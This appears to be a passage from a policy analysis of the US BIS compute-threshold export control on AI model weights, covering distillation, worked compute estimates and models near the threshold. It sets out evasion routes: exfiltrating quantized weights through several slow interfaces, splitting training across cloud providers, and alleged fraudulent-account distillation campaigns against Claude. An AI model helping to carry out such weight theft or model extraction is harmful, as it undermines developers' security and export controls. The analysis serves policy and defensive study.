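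Casper and colleagues warn of a "distillation loophole", in which a developer leaves the teacher's training out of its figures. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its reasoning model R1. The widely quoted cost of $6 million excludes R1's training. They recommend counting closed teachers and leaving out open resources, much as BIS did, but without a minimum share. They would also let regulators count resources the developer itself had released in the previous six months or so, to stop companies from publishing a component just to remove it from the total. BIS included no such safeguard, so the laboratory in the worked example could have published its data set the day before exporting the student.

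They also point out that a developer often cannot know how much computation lies behind a closed model it pays to use, and they would accept reasonable estimates. BIS did not say whether it would. A laboratory that trains on its own model's outputs has the numbers, but a start-up that buys a trillion tokens from another company's API would have to ask for them. (Foreign developers who learn from American models in this way raise a separate problem of evasion.)

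### Phi-4 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1

Because of the 10 per cent threshold, the note applies mainly to models that learn from synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, during pre-training. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a well-documented example. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give it 14 billion weights and about 10 trillion tokens of pre-training. A further stage of 250 billion tokens taught it to handle longer passages. Its own training therefore took about:

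6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.025 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations

More than half of Phi-4's pre-training data came from other models. Synthetic text made up 40 per cent of the tokens, and web pages rewritten by models made up another 15 per cent. Code made up 20 per cent, and some of it was also synthetic.

Repetition accounts for much of this. The main synthetic data set holds only about 290 billion different tokens, or 9 per cent of all the different tokens in the mixture. Phi-4 was trained on it almost 14 times, which raised the set's share of the training tokens to 40 per cent. If BIS had counted each different token only once, this set would have fallen below the threshold.

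Abdin and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, as Phi-4's teacher, but do not say how much of the training data it generated. If it generated about a fifth of the synthetic text used to train Phi-4, its share of all the training data would exceed 10 per cent. Assuming that Microsoft kept the data private, Phi-4's count would then include all the operations used to train GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed how many there were. At the end of 2024, however, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Phi-4's count would probably have stayed below the threshold even with GPT-4o's operations included. Microsoft also published Phi-4's weights, which put the model outside the control whatever its count.

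The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 are the opposite case. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning published Qwen and Llama models on R1's data. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the data set has 804,745 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and DeepSeek trained each model on it for two or three passes. Each model's fine-tuning therefore used at most 12.9 billion tokens.

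One of the students started from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta pre-trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, according to *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026). R1's data therefore account for less than 0.1 per cent of the student's training:

(1.29 × 10^10) ÷ (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 0.09 per cent

To pass 10 per cent, DeepSeek would have needed to train on about 130 times as much text, or to start from a model pre-trained on fewer than about 116 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

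The data came from more than one source, but this makes no difference. DeepSeek took about 600,000 examples from a checkpoint of R1 and drew the rest largely from its work on DeepSeek-V3. Because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, BIS would probably have treated them as variants of a single model, but even their combined share is under 0.1 per cent.

These students would not have been controlled anyway, because DeepSeek published both them and R1, and R1's training was far below 10^26 operations. But if a laboratory used the same method with a secret teacher trained with 10^27 operations and kept the student private, Technical Note 3 would still add nothing. Phi-4's developers also fine-tuned it on about 8 billion tokens, 0.08 per cent of its training. If they had used GPT-4o only at that stage, Phi-4 would have inherited nothing either.

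### Large counts for small students

The note can also cover too much. Suppose a company repeats Phi-4's recipe with a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps the student's weights private. The student's own training takes less than 1 per cent of the threshold, but its count is slightly over 2 × 10^26. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 7 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. The company would still need a licence to put it in a car for a manufacturer headquartered in India, and BIS would presume denial. A closed model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, more than a hundred times as many as the student's own training used, would need no licence under ECCN 4E091.

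BIS used computation as a proxy for what a model can do, so it matters whether small students approach their teachers' abilities. Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6), and on the MATH benchmark of competition problems (80.4 to 74.6). It scored far lower on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge (3.0 to 39.4). A model with 14 billion weights can evidently learn to reason as well as a much larger teacher in some subjects, but it cannot hold nearly as many facts. The inherited count is therefore a reasonable guide to some of Phi-4's abilities but greatly exaggerates others.

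Pistillo and Villalobos suggested another method that would treat small students more leniently. They estimated that distillation and similar techniques can cut the computation a model needs by up to a factor of ten, and proposed lowering the threshold for such models from 10^26 to 10^25. The rule would then control the student with 3 × 10^25 operations, but not the one built like Phi-4. But in one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less computation. Using that figure, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25, and the rule would control neither student.

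### How the note combined with Notes 1 and 2

BIS wrote the technical notes "for the purposes of 4E091", so the additions presumably apply throughout the entry. For a student built on published weights, this affects the Note 1 allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations. Suppose the Note 2 figure is below 10^26. A company takes a published model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, trains it further on private data from a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10^26, and does not publish the result.

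If the company adds 10^24 operations, the teacher's data account for 0.8 per cent of the model's whole training history, so the company counts no operations for the teacher and stays well within the allowance. The teacher's data would make up 100 per cent of the additional training alone, but BIS defined "operations" to include pre-training, so measuring against the whole history fits the text better.

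If the company adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the share rises to 14 per cent and the teacher's training also counts. The additional operations then total at least 2.2 × 10^26, so the model is controlled even though the company's own training was within the allowance. For this published model, the practical limit on learning from a closed teacher is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the normal allowance. A company that starts from a published model of 2.25 × 10^26 operations or more can use the full allowance of 2.5 × 10^25, because that would be no more than 10 per cent of the total.

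The company could object that nobody applied the teacher's training to the published weights. The preamble supports this objection, since BIS described the allowance there as covering additional operations "applied to" those weights, but the legal text does not include that phrase.

Under Note 2, a student model could be controlled when its teacher was not. If the Note 2 figure were 2.2 × 10^26 operations, the teacher in the worked example would be exempt at 2 × 10^26, but the smaller student would exceed the figure at 2.31 × 10^26. The laboratory would then need a licence under ECCN 4E091 to export the student but not the teacher.

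Distillation also complicates the Note 2 figure, which depends on the most efficient published methods of matching the best published model. One efficient method is to distil that model. Because its weights are public, Technical Note 3 would add only the compute used to generate the data, so the figure could be far below the compute needed to train an equally capable model without a teacher. A low figure would exempt fewer closed models. BIS did not say whether its experts should allow for this when calculating the figure.

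## How could the rule have been evaded?

Most of the hard cases so far involve developers trying to follow the rule. Someone who wanted to avoid it could have stolen the weights or passed them on, trained a model in an American data centre through a subsidiary, understated the number of operations, or used methods that get more capability out of the same number. A foreign company could also have left the weights where they were and trained its own model on their answers. (Publishing a model was a lawful way out.)

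These concerns come from different sources. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised theft and the use of American subsidiaries, and wrote provisions to address both. Pistillo and Villalobos described techniques that defeat limits on training compute, but they were writing about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act and a vetoed California bill. Casper and colleagues cited the BIS rule, but their warning about distillation was general. In February 2026, nine months after the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal, the AI company Anthropic argued that distillation undermines US export controls. The gaps described below in the security conditions, the cloud guidance and self-classification are inferences from the rule's text.

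### Theft and onward transfer

BIS wrote in the preamble that exporting an advanced model carries some risk of theft, even when the recipient is a validated company in an allied country with strong export controls. The main safeguard in BIS's storage conditions was paragraph 15 of the security guidelines, which restricted any interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months.

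For the closed model with a trillion weights in the earlier examples, which takes up two terabytes, the critical rate is:

(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

A thief with access to the server could get around this limit by quantizing the weights before sending them. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which would take about six weeks to send at the same rate. An operator that based its limit on the size of the original file would set it four times too high. The text also applies the test to each interface separately, so four interfaces, each slow enough to need seven months, could together leak the file in less than two months.

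A larger gap is that the conditions covered only validated end users and weights stored abroad, not an ordinary developer's own servers in the United States, where American laboratories presumably kept most copies of their best models. A spy who stole weights from those servers would have committed a crime, but the laboratory would not have breached the new control by guarding them badly.

A foreign recipient that passed the weights on without a licence would have broken the law, since every reexport and in-country transfer needed authorization, but a penalty could not have recovered the weights. If the recipient was a validated end user, BIS could also have revoked that status and refused it chips. A company that had only received weights under License Exception AIA had no such status to lose. It needed a yearly attestation from an outside assessor, but it did not have to file the twice-yearly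 reports that the guidelines, as AGORA reproduces them, required of validated end users.

### Training in an American cloud

BIS gave an example of the problem with foreign subsidiaries. An AI company trains a controlled model on a cluster of advanced chips supplied by a US cloud provider, and the provider transfers the weights to the company when training ends. BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the weights would then go to the company's parent if the company was the US subsidiary of a corporation based in a country to which exporting such weights required a licence.

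The example needed special guidance because giving weights to a company inside the United States is not ordinarily an export. The licence requirement applies only when the subsidiary sends the weights abroad or releases them to a foreign employee, and by then the cloud provider's part in the transaction is over. Releases to permanent staff might be exempt if the subsidiary has its own headquarters in the United States, because the exemption covers employers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country.

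BIS responded with red flag 28, the addition to its "Know Your Customer" guidance that advises providers to ask about a customer's export plans. The preamble discusses US subsidiaries, but the legal text covers any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries, including a foreign company that rents the chips directly.

The guidance relies heavily on the customer's honesty. A subsidiary could promise to keep the weights in Virginia and send them to its parent a month later. BIS encouraged providers to take further steps to find out where the weights would go, but did not specify any. A provider also has to know that the model will reach 10^26 operations. A customer could train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, moving the unfinished weights from one to the next. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but each provider would see less than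 half the threshold unless it asked about the earlier training. A front company owned by private individuals might have no foreign parent to find.

BIS was stricter about chips that had left the country. A buyer that received them under License Exception AIA had to certify that it would not, without permission, rent them out to train controlled models for companies with headquarters or parents outside the listed countries. Paragraph 7 of the guidelines placed a similar limit on validated end users, but it refers only to an "entity headquartered outside" those countries and does not mention parents, so it arguably would not cover such an entity's American subsidiary with its own head office in Delaware.

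The subsidiary also had the lawful alternative of keeping the weights in the United States and letting its parent use the model through an API, since BIS placed no new limits on remote access.

### Understating the operations

BIS let exporters classify their own models. A developer that believed its closed model was below 10^26 operations could export it under the rules for uncontrolled technology without first reporting the count or having anyone check it. The developer could ask BIS for a formal classification, but BIS would have depended largely on the developer's figures.

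The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after the diffusion rule took effect. Pistillo and Villalobos had pointed out that the chance of hiding a large unreleased teacher model depends on how thoroughly the authorities verify reports and whether they look for unreleased models. The diffusion rule did not require general reports on training, so it gave the authorities no such reports to verify.

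Suppose BIS had investigated and found that a developer had used 30,000 chips for 100 days. If they were the chips from the earlier cost estimate, which perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, the total number of operations would depend on how efficiently the developer used them.

| Share of full speed achieved | Operations in 100 days | Position against the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
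| 30 per cent | 7.8 × 10^25 | Below |
| 40 per cent | 1.04 × 10^26 | Just above |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 × 10^26 | Above |

All three shares are plausible for a large training run, so in a close case BIS would have needed the developer's training logs as well as chip records. BIS had also not specified how to count some reinforcement learning, so a developer near the threshold could have stayed just below it by choosing the more favourable reading, without falsifying any figures. Understating the total by a lot would have been riskier, because many people at a laboratory know roughly how big its main training run was, and exporting a wrongly classified model without a licence would still have been a violation.

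### More capability from the same operations

Even an accurate count of training compute can be misleading, because some techniques raise a model's capability or reduce the compute needed to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four kinds of these techniques and proposed a way for regulators to account for each. Their figures are rough because, as they acknowledge, most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings in compute.

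| Technique | Evidence they give | Remedy they propose | Treatment in the BIS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 14.4 per cent more compute gives a detectable general improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training | Counted in full, apart from the Note 1 allowance |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Savings of up to about ten times | Lower the threshold tenfold, or regulate every student of a regulated teacher | A private teacher's training counted only above the 10 per cent trigger |
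| Expanding a smaller model | Savings of 20 to 76 per cent | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 as a precaution | All training counted, with no adjustment for the saving |
| More computation per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times as much training | Add an equivalent amount to the training count | Not counted |

The fine-tuning figure comes from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. In the data they used, random variation in the error was around 1 per cent, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a fall of 2 per cent. With error falling in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the necessary increase is:

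0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more compute. BIS closed this loophole more firmly than they proposed, because it counted even a small amount of fine-tuning towards the threshold. By the same equation, the 25 per cent of fine-tuning that it let validated end users do abroad without permission would lower the error by about 3.3 per cent, so it was enough to create a noticeably better model. That model remained controlled, however. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. BIS counted those operations too, but they would rarely have changed a model's status.

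Model reuse includes two techniques besides distillation, called kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a student model learns from trained models' demonstrations and may surpass those models. In one experiment, the student matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It cut the compute needed to match an earlier model by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of two to five. Technical Note 3 would have applied to a teacher's demonstrations, but only if the student used enough of them.

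Model expansion uses the weights of a small trained model as the starting point for part of a larger one. BIS counted operations across a model's whole history, so a developer could not lower the total by counting the small and large models separately. But expansion could still reduce the number of operations needed. If it halved the compute, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would otherwise need 1.8 × 10^26, and the model would stay below the threshold.

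The fourth technique is to use more computation on each answer, by having the model reason for longer or make many attempts and select the best. It is the hardest to address with a control on weights, because the buyer can use it after the export. Suppose a developer exports a closed model trained with 10^25 operations, which needs no licence under ECCN 4E091. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a buyer that used a thousand times the usual computation on each answer might get results like those of a model trained with 10^27 operations. They add that the gains usually level off at about that point, except in mathematics and coding, and that such expensive answers may not make commercial sense. A military or a spy agency might accept the cost for a few important questions, but it would need many chips, which BIS controlled separately.

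### Distillation through an API

The rule offered much less protection against a company that bought a model's answers instead of its weights. Suppose a US laboratory has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory needs a licence to send the weights to a developer in China, and BIS presumes denial. The Chinese developer instead buys 4.3 billion tokens of answers through an API, as much text as DeepSeek used for its distilled versions of R1. It uses them to train its own model, which has 200 billion weights and has already been trained on 25 trillion other tokens. BIS's count of operations does not prevent this.

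1. ECCN 4E091 controls learned values. An answer in ordinary text is not one, so the laboratory does not export a controlled item when it sends the answer, however many operations it used to train the model.
2. The new model has a count of about 3 × 10^25 operations. The teacher's answers account for 0.017 per cent of its training, and the developer would have to train on about 2.8 trillion tokens of them to reach 10 per cent and add the teacher's operations.
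3. If the developer publishes its weights, as many Chinese companies do, the model is exempt whatever its count.
4. Even if the model were controlled, and US-controlled chips had brought it under US jurisdiction, the licence requirement would apply to transfers of the weights. A company that trains a model in China and uses it there itself does not have to transfer them to anyone.

An exporter of weights knows how many operations it used in training, is usually within reach of US courts, and has to send the controlled item to complete the sale. A foreign buyer of outputs usually does not know how many operations were used to train the teacher model, may have no assets in the United States, and never receives the controlled item.

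Paragraph 15 of the security guidelines might have helped against distillation, because it required an operator to secure a fast API "to prevent model extraction attacks". Computer scientists sometimes use that term for copying a model's behaviour through its answers, which would include distillation. But the sentence comes directly after a test of how quickly someone could extract the weights, so BIS more probably meant theft of the weights. A limit that slows the theft of weights also does little against distillation. At 127,000 bytes a second, transferring the two-terabyte model would take six months, whereas transferring 4.3 billion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, would take a day and a half.

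### The allegations about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, soon after BIS issued the rule. Within days OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". Neither published the evidence at the time. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They told reviewers of their *Nature* paper, published in September 2025, that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which include text written by AI.

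In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee, describing attempts by people linked to DeepSeek to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not name a company behind it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published by Anthropic, was the most detailed account that month. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

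Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. DeepSeek had allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gives a student model worked examples to imitate. It had also allegedly asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Under Technical Note 3, the worked examples would clearly have counted as data from a teacher model, but the grades were a doubtful case. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

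Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. It accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, put the number of training queries linked to Alibaba at 151 million.

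Few of these campaigns would have come near the 10 per cent trigger in Technical Note 3, even if the rule had been in force. The following estimates assume that each exchange produced about 5,355 tokens, the average for an example in R1's distillation data, and that the company pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens and then trained once on all the text from the exchanges.

| Accused company | Alleged exchanges | Estimated tokens | Share of the model's training |
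|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.003 per cent |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 18 billion | 0.07 per cent |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 70 billion | 0.3 per cent |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 29 million | 155 billion | 0.6 per cent |
| Alibaba, later figure | 151 million | 809 billion | 3.1 per cent |

The assumed length is probably too high for most exchanges. Even with the largest figure, Alibaba would have had to train on every answer four times to exceed 10 per cent. But small shares can matter a great deal. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make ordinary published models much better at reasoning, so even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to it could have been useful if it chose them well.

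The US government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It also describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

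The advisory is less precise about DeepSeek. NSA, CISA and FBI list a dozen US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which were all released after DeepSeek first published R1 and V3, and GPT-5 came out only in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the list cannot show how DeepSeek made the R1 of January 2025. DeepSeek could have used older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, to make it.

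The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

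Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories routinely distil their own models, but this does not answer the allegation of fraudulent accounts. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls, and the evidence it has published consists largely of its own attributions and totals. Exchange counts also do not measure how much a student model learned. The disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. It is therefore reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, but the agencies' claim that it was the "critical core" of these companies' work needs stronger evidence.

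### The chip controls as an answer

A defender of the rule could reply that BIS meant to limit developers like DeepSeek through its controls on chips, not its control on weights. In the preamble, BIS wrote that countries and users of concern would be unable to train their own weights without "thousands of advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). On this view, the licence requirement for weights was meant to stop them from getting a finished model.

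Anthropic goes further, arguing that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls. It also argues that observers unaware of the distillation wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls have failed.

The reply is right about pre-training. A few billion tokens of answers cannot replace the trillions from which a model learns language and general knowledge, so someone still has to do that computation. Reinforcement learning can also take many chips, and Anthropic says the companies used tasks and grades from Claude for that too.

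But training on the answers themselves is cheap. Suppose a company has a model with 200 billion weights and trains it on 155 billion tokens, the estimate for Alibaba's campaign from April to June:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^11) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, a thousand chips could do this in a little over five days. The company could start from published weights instead of pre-training the model itself. Chip controls can therefore hold back a developer's own base models and reinforcement learning, but they do much less to limit how much it can copy from a better model once it has a good starting point. Distillation also weakens the controls by reducing the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of ability.

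BIS could have required a licence for API access, at least for companies based in arms-embargoed countries. Resellers would then have faced penalties under export law, whereas Anthropic could only close their accounts and enforce its terms of service. The requirement would probably not have stopped the campaigns, because Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies and they allegedly used false identities to get access. Martindale describes buying other people's conversations with a model as a route that remains hard to close, and a company that uses it does not need an account. A broad requirement would also have burdened the ordinary foreign customers whose access BIS wanted to preserve.

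In 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommended that AI companies themselves watch for suspicious accounts, share information about attacks, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the data would be less useful for training.

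## Which models of 2025 and 2026 would the rule have caught?

In February 2025, a month after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, it was the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations. No developer ever had to classify a model under ECCN 4E091, but public estimates give a rough idea of which models the control would have covered. It would have covered xAI's largest closed models and perhaps a few others, but it would probably have missed several of the most capable models of 2026.

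### Closed models above and near the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models probably trained with at least 10^25 operations, and it estimated that only two of them had used more than 10^26. It later added an estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The last column of the table assumes that the Note 2 figure was below 10^26, so Note 2 exempted no closed models.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate of operations | Precision of the estimate | Status under ECCN 4E091 |
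|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Not stated | Controlled |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Controlled while closed |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Speculative | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Probably not controlled |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 5 × 10^25 | Speculative | Probably not controlled |
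| o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Above 10^25, with no figure | Speculative | Unknown |

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is fairly solid, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is little more than an educated guess. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than earlier Claude models and might be on the scale of "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. But its estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 differ by a factor of seven, and only one of them is above the threshold.

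When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI often infers the number of operations from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. BIS could not have enforced a threshold with estimates like these and would have needed the developers' own records.

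### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but wrote that compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

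The totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first phase, according to a social media clarification relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). They are therefore close to what BIS meant by "operations".

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from hardware and prices, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series but now thought versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold. If Fable is above the threshold and those versions are below it, BIS would have required a licence to send Fable's weights abroad but not those of several Opus models that were among the best available when they came out.

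Estimates of computation based on benchmarks run high, plausibly because a developer can get a good score by using better methods instead of more computation. In its accuracy check, Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model that had taken about 10^24. An outsider who calibrates on public models will likewise overestimate the computation used by a closed developer with more efficient private methods.

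### The generation that BIS expected

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year". It expected the next generation to reach 10^26 operations.

Past trends supported the forecast. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It had earlier projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024, and a later extrapolation implied about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. But in September 2026 the largest training run it knew of was still the one for Grok 4, a model more than a year old. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Some company may have done a run that large without disclosing it, but Kaplan's account suggests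 that Anthropic, at least, mostly did not need one.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two explanations for the pause. Developers had limited computing capacity, and they had found cheaper ways to improve their models, particularly by teaching a finished model to reason through problems. For a time, this gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost of more pre-training. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expected the pause to be temporary. The article also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models.

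BIS correctly predicted that somebody would soon train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold did not separate a new generation of models from the old one, as BIS had expected. xAI passed it without getting far ahead of its competitors, and Anthropic advanced the state of the art with models trained below it.

### Teachers and successive versions

Anthropic's total for a model might have differed from BIS's. Technical Note 3 added the operations used to train a private teacher model when the teacher's private outputs made up more than 10 per cent of the student's training, but Kaplan's totals presumably cover only the operations applied to each model itself.

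Nesov speculated that Anthropic might have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the base model of Mythos 5. Neither model's total is public, but suppose that a student had 8 × 10^25 operations of its own training and a closed teacher had 3 × 10^26. The teacher's data would have to account for more than 8 × 10^24 of the student's operations. If the student used 450 billion weights for each token, Nesov's rough guess for the Opus 4 series, this would take:

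(8 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^12 tokens

If a student model were trained on more than three trillion tokens of private text from its teacher, its count would jump to at least 3.8 × 10^26 and ECCN 4E091 would control it. Developers can produce that much synthetic text for pre-training, but they would be unlikely to use that much in ordinary fine-tuning. Technical Note 3 could have brought some of Anthropic's models back under control, but only if the company had trained them on a very large amount of text from larger models.

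A developer could also have crossed the threshold gradually. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI keep training the same base models and release improved versions along the way. A first version trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not have needed an export licence, but a successor trained with another 1.5 × 10^25 would have, even if customers saw only a modest update.

### A fixed threshold and improving methods

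Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about six each year. Over two years, roughly the time from the rule's publication to December 2026, the gain would be 6 × 6 = 36. A model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would then take:

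10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

That is slightly less than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. Conversely, a developer that used just under 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 could get a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations two years earlier. On this estimate, developers could by then train models equivalent to those BIS worried about in January 2025 with far fewer operations than its threshold.

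The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. At the lowest rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would still take 8.3 × 10^25 two years later, and the threshold would have needed little adjustment. At three times a year, it would take 1.1 × 10^25. At the highest rate, it would take about 10^21, which is hard to believe.

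An average rate may also not apply equally to large and small developers. The research organisation Forethought discusses evidence that most of the measured progress comes from a few methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an invented example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. If most progress is of this kind, a small group with few chips gains much less from it than a leading laboratory. BIS would have had good reason to lower its threshold over time, but not necessarily by a factor of six each year.

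The count also left out the experiments a laboratory runs to learn how to train a model efficiently. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs of released models. A competitor that learns which methods worked can skip much of the other 90 per cent, so it may reach a similar result with much less computing power overall, even if its final run is just as large.

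### The largest published models

None of the published models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 data came close to 10^26 operations. The last column below shows how much private training a developer could have added to each one before reaching the threshold.

| Published model | Operations | Private training possible below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
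| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 operations, would have been the highest in the table, but the model was still in training when the estimate was made. All these models are below the 7.5 × 10^25 operations at which the Note 1 allowance would have begun to matter.

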